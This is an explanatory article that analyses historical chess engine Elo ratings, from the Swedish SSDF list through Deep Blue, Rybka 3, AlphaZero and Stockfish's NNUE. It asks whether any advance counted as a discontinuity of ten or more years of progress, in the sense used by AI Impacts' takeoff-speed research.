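# Chess engine ratings over time: did Deep Blue or later engines break the trend?

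## What AI Impacts measured and found

A chess engine is a program, with or without special hardware, that chooses chess moves. In February 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, asked whether the playing strength of the best engines had ever jumped far ahead of its past trend. The group's *Historic trends in chess AI* found no such jump from 1984 to 2018, since no single advance was worth ten years of earlier progress. The largest advance, in 2008, put the best program about four years ahead of the trend. These findings all depend on one Swedish rating list, which never included Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

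Alan Turing published the first program able to play a full game of chess in 1951, and worked out its moves on paper. Engines look ahead through possible sequences of moves and evaluate the resulting positions. They improve when programmers write better software, and when a faster computer allows the same software to look further ahead.

People who study the future of AI disagree about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how abruptly the world will change as a result. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) addressed this question by collecting historical trends in technology, including ship size, explosives and chess, and checking how often progress had jumped ahead of its past rate. The group reasoned that a sudden jump in AI would be more likely than gradual progress to surprise people and to shift power on a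 large scale.

### Elo ratings and the Swedish list

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, inferred from game results. If one player's rating is higher than another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 400 rating points, the power of ten in the formula is 0.1 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91 points from 100 games. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the predictions.

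The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, from its Swedish name) began rating chess computers in 1984 by playing them against one another. Its members tested them at home on their own machines. According to an SSDF FAQ from about 1995, they played at tournament pace, 40 moves in two hours, and aimed for matches of 20 games. Each program played a range of opponents, including old ones, because programmers sometimes tuned their opening moves to beat current rivals. The association's software used Elo's formula to calculate a program's rating from its opponents' average rating and the points it scored against them. A program needed at least 100 games to enter the list.

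Games between computers can determine only the differences between their ratings. To set the overall level of the ratings, the SSDF also used several hundred serious games between computers and Swedish players.

The association regarded matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as meaningless, but the ratings on its list span far more than that. The leader at the end of 1984, a dedicated chess computer called Novag Super Constellation, was rated 1631, and the leader at the end of 2018, Stockfish 9, was rated 3502. Under the rating formula, the older machine would score about one point in 48,000 games against the newer one. The two can be compared without playing each other because a chain of games between intermediate programs connects them. That chain grew to 162,991 games by 435 computers, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

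### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a jump ahead of the past trend a discontinuity and measures its size in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. A researcher picks a metric, here the year-end rating of the top program on the SSDF list, and judges for each new data point whether the trend up to then looks linear (a constant amount of progress each year) or exponential (a constant percentage). The past rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that trend, rather than the slope of a line fitted through all the points. Dividing the new gain by the past rate converts it to years of progress, and subtracting the years that actually passed gives the size of the discontinuity.

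A discontinuity of ten years or more is "substantial", and one of a hundred years or more is "large". A point far from the extrapolated line is unsurprising if the earlier data are sparse or erratic, so a researcher also judged each discontinuity by eye and labelled it "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend.

For chess, AI Impacts assumed a linear trend in Elo ratings. The table shows the procedure applied to 2008 and, for comparison, to 1999, with year-end ratings from the Wikipedia table the study used.

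| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New leader | Chess Tiger 12.0, 2594 | Deep Rybka 3, 3238 |
| Leader a year earlier | Fritz 5.0, 2460 | Rybka 2.3.1, 2935 |
| Past rate, from 1631 in 1984 | 829 points in 14 years, or 59.2 a year | 1,304 points in 23 years, or 56.7 a year |
| Gain | 134 points | 303 points |
| Gain in years of past progress | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Less the one year that passed | 1.3 | 4.3 |

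The 4.3-year figure agrees with the four years that AI Impacts reported. By the same calculation, 1999 ranks second for the whole period, so 2008 stands out, but it still falls well short of the threshold. A ten-year discontinuity in 2008 would have required eleven years of progress in one year, or about 624 points, for a rating near 3560. The top-rated engines did not reach that level until 2020.

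The result depends partly on where the trend begins. Progress on the list slowed after 2001, to about 38 points a year up to 2007. Measured against those six years alone, the 2008 gain was about seven years ahead of trend. Measured against the faster 1984 to 2001 trend, extended forward, Deep Rybka 3 was only 1.3 years ahead, because much of the jump made up for the slow years before it. AI Impacts' figure lies between these two, and all three are below ten years.

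### Points or winning odds

Elo is a logarithmic scale. When the stronger player is rated d points higher, the expected ratio of game points it wins to game points it loses is 10^(d/400), so each extra 400 rating points multiplies these odds by ten. Someone who cares about winning games might find the odds a more natural measure than the rating, and 2008 can look very different in terms of odds.

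By the formula, the best program of 2007 would beat the best program of 1984 at odds of about 1,820 to 1, and the best program of 2008 would do so at about 10,400 to 1. The odds grew by an average of 79 a year from 1984 to 2007, then by about 8,590 in 2008, equal to 109 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of about 108 years, which AI Impacts classes as "large".

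A straight line fits those odds poorly, though, because they had been growing by a factor of about 1.39 a year on average. Even 1999 comes out more than 15 years ahead of a linear trend. The odds grew 5.7-fold in 2008, which would take 5.3 years at the average rate, so the 2008 jump is again 4.3 years ahead of an exponential trend.

AI Impacts' rule for fitting trends leads to this second reading. The researchers expected trends to be linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else. They tended to treat a curve as linear if it did not bend upwards, and leaned towards an exponential in doubtful cases. The rule therefore fits a straight line to ratings, which do not bend upwards, and an exponential to odds, which do. Both fits must give the same number of years because the odds are the exponential of the rating.

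This agreement does not settle a question from a LessWrong commenter who was looking at a graph of chess ratings. The commenter asked whether, insofar as chess skill had anything to do with general intelligence, the jump brought machines a little closer to it or a lot closer. Another participant replied that a jump consists of only two points, which fit any curve, so only the longer trend can be linear or exponential. That is correct, and AI Impacts also relies on the longer trend. But the first commenter was also asking how much a rating point matters, and AI Impacts' count of years measures only how early an advance came.

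### How far to trust the data

AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia and stated that it had not verified them. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* also uses the series secondhand, with numbers for 1985 to 2019 that its staff copied by hand from a Chess.com video.

*The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives the SSDF's full ratings for July 2020. It lists Super Constellation at 1637, Rybka 2.3.1 at 2923 and Deep Rybka 3 at 3194. These differ a little from the year-end figures because the SSDF recalculated every rating from all the games played by then. Using the 2020 ratings as a check reduces the 2008 discontinuity from 4.3 years to about 3.8.

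Chance in the game results makes only slightly more difference. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* includes an SSDF list from soon after the jump, with Deep Rybka 3 at 3227 (+36/−31) and Rybka 2.3.1 at 2925 (±24). The margins cover 95% probability. Moving both ratings to the ends of their margins gives a discontinuity of 3.4 years if they move towards each other and 5.4 years if they move apart.

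Changes in the test computers are a more serious problem. The list's "standard hardware" stayed the same for only a few years at a time. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) records six standards, from a Pentium at 90 MHz to an eight-core AMD Ryzen at 3,600 MHz. The SSDF estimated that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 points, which is more than an average year's progress on the list. The year-end series therefore measures program and computer together, and hardware improvements that reached shops gradually reached the list in steps. In the Wikipedia table, each of the five gains of more than 100 points (1985, 1990, 1999, 2001 and 2008) came in a year when the new leader ran on a faster processor than the old one. These steps make the series look jumpier than the underlying technology, which strengthens the finding that no jump equalled ten years of progress.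 The 2008 jump equalled four years of progress, but it is hard to interpret as a leap in chess programming because a new computer and a new program arrived together.

The SSDF also lowered the general level of its ratings several times. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six cuts between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points, and one of 100 points in 2000. The association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explained the 2000 cut in a statement that the statistician Jeff Sonas quoted at length (Sonas 2003, in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*). Since 1991 the level had been based on 337 games against Swedish players, all from 1987 to 1991. By the late 1990s the best programs were doing worse against people than their ratings implied. Karlsson compared the list with recent tournament games between computers and rated humans, found the ratings about 100 points too high, and lowered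 them all by that amount.

A cut like that would distort the trend if it fell in the middle of the series, but somebody seems to have restated the earlier years. The website of the chess program Rebel preserves the SSDF list of 26 November 1999, with Chess Tiger 12.0 in first place at 2696, while the Wikipedia table lists the same program at 2594 for that year. The 1984 figure is also within six points of the one in the 2020 list, so the cuts of the 1980s left no visible break either. If every rating moved by the same amount, AI Impacts' calculation is unaffected, because it uses only the differences between ratings.

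Programs were gaining about 70 points a year on the list, but Sonas also doubted that they were gaining nearly as much against people, a problem that lowering every rating by the same amount would not fix. An engine that searches slightly deeper than another finds everything its opponent finds and a little more, but this advantage counts for less against a human who was never looking that far ahead. If Sonas was right and the list exaggerated progress by a constant factor, that factor would inflate both the 2008 gain and the past rate, and would cancel when one is divided by the other. The comparison would be distorted only if the exaggeration varied from period to period. Even so, readers cannot take a rating of 3238 as a forecast of results against grandmasters.

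The series has one point a year, with none for 1994. Each point shows the strongest machine that the SSDF had managed to test, which may not have been the strongest in existence. Around 1995 the SSDF admitted that the TASC R30, a strong and expensive chess computer, was missing from its list because neither the maker nor any retailer would lend one. The R30 was a commercial product and later got its rating, but a machine that was never for sale could stay off the list permanently.

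### Chess among the other trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had a large one. Nuclear weapons, for instance, increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about seven thousand years of earlier progress. Chess was among the 18 trends with no substantial discontinuity, as were particle accelerator energy and telecommunications cable capacity.

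The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of progress that might have been discontinuous and looked for trends likely to contain a leap, so they regard 20 out of 38 as a loose upper bound on how common such leaps are among all technologies. They also warned that the collection probably contains many minor errors.

The chess series covers only 34 years, while some of the other trends run for centuries and the tallest-structure series goes back to the pyramids. On average, AI Impacts found one large and robust discontinuity per thousand years of trend, so a 34-year record would contain about 0.03 of them. The absence of a hundred-year jump in chess would therefore be expected even if chess were as prone to such jumps as the other trends. The absence of a ten-year jump is more informative, because smaller discontinuities were more common. AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities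 across the 38 trends, of which 39 were large.

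## Deep Blue against the trend

The SSDF tested only standard hardware, which ruled out Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. AI Impacts therefore mentions the machine only as background and does not measure the most famous advance in computer chess. Placing Deep Blue on a trend requires an estimate of its strength from other evidence and a choice of earlier machines to compare it with.

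### The machine and its predecessors

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built at IBM. The 1997 version connected a supercomputer of 30 processors to 480 chess chips, 16 for each processor. Hsu (1999) explains how the processors and chips divided a search 12 plies deep, where a ply is one move by one player. One processor searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four. Every four plies multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, so the chips handled more than 99% of them. The search reached about 40 plies along forcing lines.

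Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, using an evaluation function with more than 8,000 features. In an ordinary program, a more detailed evaluation takes longer and leaves less time for looking ahead. Deep Blue's chips evaluated positions in hardware in a fixed time, so features built into the chip did not slow the search. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position.

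Campbell and colleagues give the following speeds for Deep Blue and its predecessors, which began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue (1996) | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
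| Deep Blue (1997) | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |
| Deep Blue Jr., a small version used for practice | 1997 | 24 | 20–30 million |

Kasparov beat the first Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The team decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, though it also more than doubled the number of chips. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. In searches longer than a minute, it averaged 126 million positions a second.

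### How strong was Deep Blue?

A performance rating is the Elo rating that would make a player's result in one event the expected one. The World Chess Federation's January 1997 list, reproduced in *1997 in chess*, has Kasparov at 2795. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points and conceded 2.5, so

performance rating = 2795 + 400 × log₁₀(3.5/2.5) = 2795 + 58 = 2853

Hsu took Kasparov's rating as about 2815 and estimated Deep Blue's at about 2875, but warned that six games were too few to take the figure very seriously. Half a point more or less in the match would have changed that estimate by about 60 rating points. The standard deviation of Deep Blue's results was about 0.34 points per game, so the standard error of its average over six games was 0.34/√6, or 0.14. Near a score of 58%, each extra 0.01 in the average adds about seven rating points, so the standard error is about 100 rating points and the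 95% margin is roughly 200 either way.

The match result may also overstate Deep Blue's strength for reasons other than luck. The 1997 version played no games outside the match, so Kasparov had none to study beforehand. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) had estimated that studying a computer's games could be worth 200 points to Kasparov. Hsu also recalls that in 1984 the International Master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength to him, 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. A match against one well-prepared opponent can go very differently from a series of games against many.

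In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan estimates ratings from the quality of the moves, as judged by the later engine Rybka 3, rather than from match scores. He rates Deep Blue's 1997 moves at 2850 ± 190, very close to its performance rating, and its 1996 moves at 2915 ± 200, even though it lost that match. He rates Kasparov's 1997 moves at only 2585 ± 260, which suggests that Kasparov played below his usual standard and that a calculation starting from his 2795 rating overestimates Deep Blue. Regan treats these estimates as provisional, and the method measures a player's accuracy better than the difficulty of the problems they set an opponent.

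Deep Blue Jr. provides a little more evidence. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s, and Hsu put its rating above 2700. After the match, Levy (1997) extrapolated from search speed and yearly progress and judged that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Karpov was at 2760 on the January list and the next two players were at 2740, so a place in the top four implies a rating of about 2750 or more. It does not imply a higher Elo rating than Kasparov's, and neither does winning the match, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out. A range of 2750 to 2900 fits most of this evidence.

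### On the Swedish trend

At the end of 1996, Rebel 8.0 led the SSDF list with a rating of 2337. The list's top rating had risen 706 points in the 12 years since 1984, or 58.8 points a year. The calculation below applies AI Impacts' method as if Deep Blue had entered the list in 1997, though AI Impacts did not make this calculation itself.

| Deep Blue's assumed rating | Gain over 2337 | Gain in years of past progress | Years ahead of trend |
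|---|---|---|---|
| 2750 | 413 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 2850 | 513 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| 2900 | 563 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 2985 | 648 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

On these figures, Deep Blue was further ahead of the trend than any program on the list, including the 2008 leader, which was four years ahead, but it probably fell short of a substantial discontinuity. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because a 200-point margin of error shifts Deep Blue's lead by 3.4 years in either direction.

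The comparison also assumes that a rating of 2337 on the Swedish SSDF list represents the same strength as 2337 among human players. The SSDF cut its ratings by 100 points in 2000, so an error of that size is plausible. Each 100 points of error changes Deep Blue's lead by 1.7 years. A Deep Blue rated 2850 was 6.0 years ahead if Rebel 8.0 was worth 2437 against people, and 9.4 years ahead if Rebel was worth 2237. With Deep Blue at 2900 and Rebel at 2237, the lead would exceed ten years.

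In early 1997 the Deep Blue team tested one of the machine's chips against two leading commercial programs, and the chip won 10–0. A hardware bug and a reduced clock speed had slowed it to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so it searched about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro PC. After 30 more games, some played by Deep Blue Jr., the chips had scored 38 points out of 40. Hsu converted this to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the formula, but dismissed it as a measure of real strength because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same positional weaknesses.

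That objection is a good one when judging how Deep Blue would do against people. It has less force here, because SSDF ratings came from games between computers and would have counted those wins in full. If the PC programs were at about 2400, allowing some 70 points for a computer with twice the clock speed of Rebel's, the chips would have been at 2700 to 2900. The full Deep Blue searched about six times as many positions a second as Deep Blue Jr., which might add another 150 points and put it 8 to 11 years ahead of the trend. This is a rough extrapolation from 40 games that the designers arranged, and the SSDF required 100 games. Still, if the SSDF had tested Deep Blue, AI Impacts might have found a ten-year jump.

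Much of that lead would have predated 1997, because special-purpose chess machines had been well ahead of home computers for years. Regan gives Deep Thought's rating as 2552, about 560 points above the best home machine on the SSDF list at the end of 1988. Deep Blue's lead over the 1997 leader was only about 430 points. Comparing a supercomputer with a series of home computers makes this long-standing gap look like a sudden advance.

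### Against the strongest machines of any size

It is fairer to compare Deep Blue with earlier machines of its own kind. Hsu and colleagues put Deep Thought 2 at close to 2600 by 1995, about 200 points below Kasparov. A rating of 2850 for Deep Blue was therefore a gain of about 250 points in two years.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a much longer record of past progress, covering chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They improved by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. At that rate, 250 points would take 6.6 years. Subtracting the two years that passed puts Deep Blue about five years ahead of the trend.

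Their average includes machines that came after Deep Blue, which AI Impacts' method would not allow. A rate based only on earlier machines can start from a 1957 program that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec rated at about 800, though AI Impacts could find no source for that figure. Progress from 800 to 2600 in 38 years averages 47 points a year, which puts Deep Blue a little over three years ahead of the trend. At either rate, the jump is about the size of the one in 2008.

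Starting the trend at Deep Thought gives a very different answer. Going from 2552 in 1988 to 2600 in 1995 is a gain of 48 points in seven years, or about 7 a year, which would put Deep Blue 34 years ahead of the trend. But Hsu and colleagues also say that Deep Thought was roughly 350 points weaker than Kasparov in October 1989, which would make it about 2450. The past rate is then 25 points a year, and the lead falls to eight years. A disagreement of 100 points over Deep Thought's rating changes the lead by 26 years because the calculation divides by a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If Deep Thought were rated 2600, the past rate would be zero and the lead infinite.

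The flat stretch also reflects one team's building schedule. Deep Thought 2 was an interim machine with processors about as fast as Deep Thought's, while Hsu spent more than three years designing a new chip. Few groups were building such machines, and each took years to finish one, so progress at the very top came in steps. Seven flat years between two steps are therefore a poor guide to how fast computer chess was advancing.

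### Computing power as the yardstick

For 31 of their programs, Thompson and colleagues compared ratings with computing power, measured in positions searched per second. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They also quote the rule the Deep Blue team used to plan its hardware, a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

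Deep Thought 2 searched 4 to 7 million positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in the match, which is 23 times the middle of that range, or 1.36 tenfold steps. The team's rule predicts a gain of about 270 points for that increase, and the slope found by Thompson and colleagues predicts about 330. The observed gain was about 250. By this measure, Deep Blue did not rise above the trend and may have been slightly weaker than its speed implied. According to Regan, a chart by Moravec also places Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750, well under the line through earlier machines' ratings and search depths.

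Deep Blue's builders had made a similar forecast before the match. Hsu and colleagues started from Deep Thought's 350-point deficit against Kasparov and added the 200 points he might gain by studying its games. Experience with earlier machines suggested that each additional ply added about 200 points, so closing the 550-point gap would require roughly three plies. Each ply required about six times the speed, so three required about 216 times Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second, or about 150 million. They estimated that this was the minimum speed needed to match Kasparov. Two years later, Deep Blue narrowly beat him while averaging 126 million positions a second.

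This success was limited, since the same paper raised the possibility that a system with just eight chips could match an unprepared Kasparov, and in 1996 a machine with 216 chips lost to him 4–2. Experts had also disagreed about the curve. According to Regan, in 1990 Hsu and others projected a rating of 3400 for a search of 14 or 15 plies, while Hans Berliner's group argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue ended up between the two forecasts.

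The statistical relationship is also looser than it appears from the 88% figure. Ratings typically fall about 180 points from the fitted line, so a single machine landing near it proves little. The data sources also include the builders' own papers on Deep Blue. Two things that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other. When Thompson and colleagues instead compared changes in rating with changes in computing power, the estimate fell to 93 points per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 55. At that rate, faster search would explain only about half of Deep Blue's gain. They regard this as a harsh test, since programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware.

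Some of the gain must have come from chess knowledge. The slowed chip that beat commercial programs 10–0 had no advantage in positions per second, though it did far more work on each position than a PC could at that speed. Counting positions leaves out that extra computation and the months that the team and its grandmasters spent on the evaluation function.

Deep Blue stands out for how much computation IBM was willing to buy. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used for chess grew by an average of 38% a year. At that rate, a 23-fold increase takes nearly ten years, but IBM's machines achieved it in six, counting from Deep Thought 2's debut. The cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts a much later engine's rating at about 3,000 on a 1997-level PC. Better software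 could therefore also have improved play, but faster hardware was the option open to IBM at the time.

Whether computer chess had a substantial discontinuity in 1997 depended partly on how much hardware IBM chose to pay for. In 1995 the team was planning a machine with 1,024 chips and an effective speed of around a billion positions a second, eight times what Deep Blue averaged in the match. Under the 200-point rule, that machine would have been about 180 points stronger, at roughly 3030, above the 2985 needed for a ten-year discontinuity on the Swedish trend. Hsu wrote that anyone willing to spend the money could build a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue without designing a faster chip.

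### The news and the change in strength

The public response was out of proportion to the machine's improvement. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu reports 78 million web hits and 5 to 7 billion media impressions from the rematch, and notes that IBM's stock rose the next day. People were reacting to the defeat of a world champion, so a machine that made the same 250-point advance from 2200 to 2450 would have attracted much less attention.

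Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6 against Kasparov in 1996 and 3½ in 1997. With Kasparov rated 2795 for both matches, its performance rating rose by about 180 points, but the margin of error on the difference between two six-game results is nearly 300. Regan analyzed the moves and found no improvement from 1996 to 1997. If the strongest machines had advanced from 2600 in 1995 at the long-run average of 37.6 points a year, they would have reached Kasparov's rating in about 2000, three years after the second match.

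## Later engines: Rybka, AlphaZero and Stockfish

The largest jump on the SSDF list was 303 points. It came in 2008, eleven years after Deep Blue's victory, from Deep Rybka 3, a commercial program on a desktop PC. AI Impacts puts the jump at four years ahead of trend, but that figure includes whatever part of the gain came from the SSDF's new test computers.

### Rybka 3 and the new computers

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) estimates how much Rybka 3 and the new computers each contributed to the jump in SSDF ratings. The new machines had twice the clock speed, four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Programs on the SSDF list gained 120 points on average when the hardware changed. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, kept their old hardware standard. Both also show a large jump when Rybka 3 arrived, but the SSDF jump is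 roughly 120 points bigger. Subtracting that difference leaves about 183 points for the program, or 3.2 years of progress at the past rate of 56.7 points a year, so Rybka 3 was about two years ahead of the trend.

The 120 points are an average over many programs, and Rybka may have gained more. Grace also quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that each doubling of processor speed adds 60 points and each doubling of the number of processors adds 40. With about 30 more for the 64-bit system, the new computer would be worth 170 points, and the program would be only 1.3 years ahead. A comment under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* claimed that the 2008 jump was an artifact of the Swedish list and didn't appear in similar lists. But Grace charted archived copies of CCRL and CEGT and found the jump in both, so the comment is probably wrong.

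Taking out the hardware also makes the comparison uneven, because the past rate still includes two decades of faster computers. Grace's estimates, which are very noisy, are consistent with hardware causing about half of progress in chess. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* describes a cleaner test from 2010, in which the programmer Robert Hyatt compared two versions of the engine Crafty on the same hardware. The new version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 one, a gain of 24 points a year. If better software alone added 24 to 28 points a year, Rybka 3's 183 points equaled 6.5 to 7.6 years of programming progress, putting it about six years ahead. Rybka 3's programming was therefore more exceptional than the two-year figure implies, though still less than ten years ahead.

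The two large jumps on the CCRL chart, in 2006 and 2008, both came from new versions of Rybka, while twelve other changes of leader are barely visible. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) attributes part of Rybka's leap to Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine with its creator, Vasik Rajlich, and tuned its evaluation function by field testing. One unusually good product seems to explain the jumps better than a general advance in the field does.

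Nothing comparable followed for years. The top SSDF rating was 3238 at the end of 2008 and 3241 at the end of 2013. In between, it drifted down to 3216, which reflects recalculated ratings, since the older programs were still available. By 2012 the top rating was back on the 1984–2007 trend, which predicted 3219 for that year, when the leader was rated 3221. Rybka 3 had reached that level about four years ahead of the trend.

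Grace found no progress after 2008 on the other lists either. Part of the stall on the Swedish list came from the hardware, because every year-end leader from 2008 to 2016 ran on the same type of computer. The top rating rose by 128 points in those eight years, or 16 a year. The list may also have missed some progress, since Houdini, which Grace described in 2013 as the top-rated program, never appears among its year-end leaders.

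### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero in December 2017. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. Engines such as the open-source Stockfish searched tens of millions of positions a second and evaluated them with formulas that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many and evaluated each with a large neural network.

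AlphaZero never entered the SSDF list, but DeepMind published two sets of games against Stockfish 8. The rating formula converts them into leads.

| | Published in 2017 | Published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Rating lead | 100 | 52 |
| 95% margin from chance | ±33 | ±8 |
| Years of progress at 54 points a year | 1.8 | 1.0 |

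Stockfish 8 was about a year old when DeepMind announced AlphaZero. With that year subtracted, AlphaZero was less than a year ahead of the trend based on the 2017 result and level with it based on the 2018 result. Measured against the much slower progress of 2008 to 2016, its leads were about five years and two years, both still under ten.

Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions of the 2017 match. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing searched positions. *AB and NN chess engines* (2025) agrees that this was not Stockfish's strongest configuration but still considers the result impressive. For the 2018 match, DeepMind allowed each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move and gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half, which suggests that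 the 2017 conditions had hurt Stockfish. The hardware remained hard to compare, since AlphaZero, like Deep Blue, used specialized chips, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

AlphaZero's method was new, but other programs were not far behind it in playing strength. In 2018 the SSDF's top rating rose 96 points when Stockfish 9 replaced Komodo 11.01. Both engines used human-written evaluation and ran on the same type of computer. The 96-point gain, made within a year or so by an engine of the older kind, was about as large as AlphaZero's 2017 lead.

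Elo may understate AlphaZero's superiority, though. It won 26 games for every one it lost in the 2018 match, and the formula still gives it only 52 points, because 84% of the games were draws. If a share D of the games are draws and the stronger player never loses, its rating lead is

largest possible lead = 400 × log₁₀((2 − D)/D)

If 72% of games are drawn, a match can show a rating gap of at most 100 points. AlphaZero reached that limit in the 2017 match by not losing a game. The limit falls to 35 points with 90% draws and 17 points with 95%. A much better engine can therefore look only slightly better when its opponent is good enough to draw most games.

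### NNUE and Stockfish's own records

In 2020 Stockfish's developers also began using a neural network to evaluate positions. The network, called NNUE (short for "efficiently updatable neural network"), is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Most moves change only a few of its inputs, so the program updates the previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish kept its fast search and gained a better evaluation function.

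Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a conspicuous jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020. They took the Stockfish project's own Elo estimates for versions from 2013 to 2024 and converted them into efficiency, meaning how much less computation a newer version needs to play at the same level. A gain of E points multiplies efficiency by exp(E/143), so efficiency doubles with every 99 points or so. The 2020 jump was so clear that they fitted a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps. Even in simulations of that model, jumps of this kind were uncommon.

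On the Swedish list, the top rating rose from 3529 to 3573 in 2020, when Stockfish 12, with NNUE, replaced Stockfish 10. That 44-point gain equals 0.8 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the new leader was slightly behind the trend.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of opponents. Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones, and small improvements produce larger rating gaps between near-identical programs. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) gives a gap of 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in the project's own tests, but 379 on CCRL, where they play many different engines. If the same ratio held in 2020, the SSDF's 44 points would correspond to about 73 in Stockfish's tests.

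The two series also record progress at different intervals. Erdil and colleagues had 255 data points over about eleven years, or about one every two weeks, so a network introduced between two points appears as a vertical step. The SSDF series has one point a year, which combines the network's effect with that of every other change that year. By the conversion formula, Stockfish's average efficiency growth of 55% a year corresponds to about 63 rating points, so an abrupt gain of about 70 points would be slightly more than an average year's progress. Efficiency also grows exponentially with rating, so the same gain in points makes a taller step on a linear efficiency scale in 2020 than in 2013. Frequent draws limited Stockfish 12's rating lead over the other top engines on the list.

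NNUE was a real and sudden improvement in one program. But AI Impacts asked about the best engine's strength from year to year, and the relevant SSDF result shows no jump.

### New programs on old computers

Several people have tried to separate the effects of better programs and faster computers by running engines at the speeds of computers from another era. They wanted to measure chess's hardware overhang, meaning how much better existing computers could have played with better software.

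In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search and simulated 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older engines. Hippke then estimated which year's computers could run at each speed. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, 2850, at about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994. By this estimate, a PC from three years before the Deep Blue match could have done what the supercomputer did if it had run later software. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach 3000.

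Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021. These are some of the ratings from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8's rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

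Halving the search lowers an engine's rating very little at high speeds and a great deal at low ones. The 2021 version also used measured search speeds, where the 2020 version had used a general index of processor speed. This change moved the date at which a PC could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, and lowered the earlier rating estimate of about 3,000 for a 1997 PC. PC programs actually reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so the overhang was roughly ten years instead of fifteen.

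The dates are less reliable than the ratings. According to the same post, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. At three minutes a move, the SSDF's tournament pace, it would search about 1.1 million positions, and the table lists Stockfish 8 at 3205 for that number. The revised estimate may therefore be too cautious. But these ratings are on the CCRL scale, which may not match the scale of Kasparov's rating.

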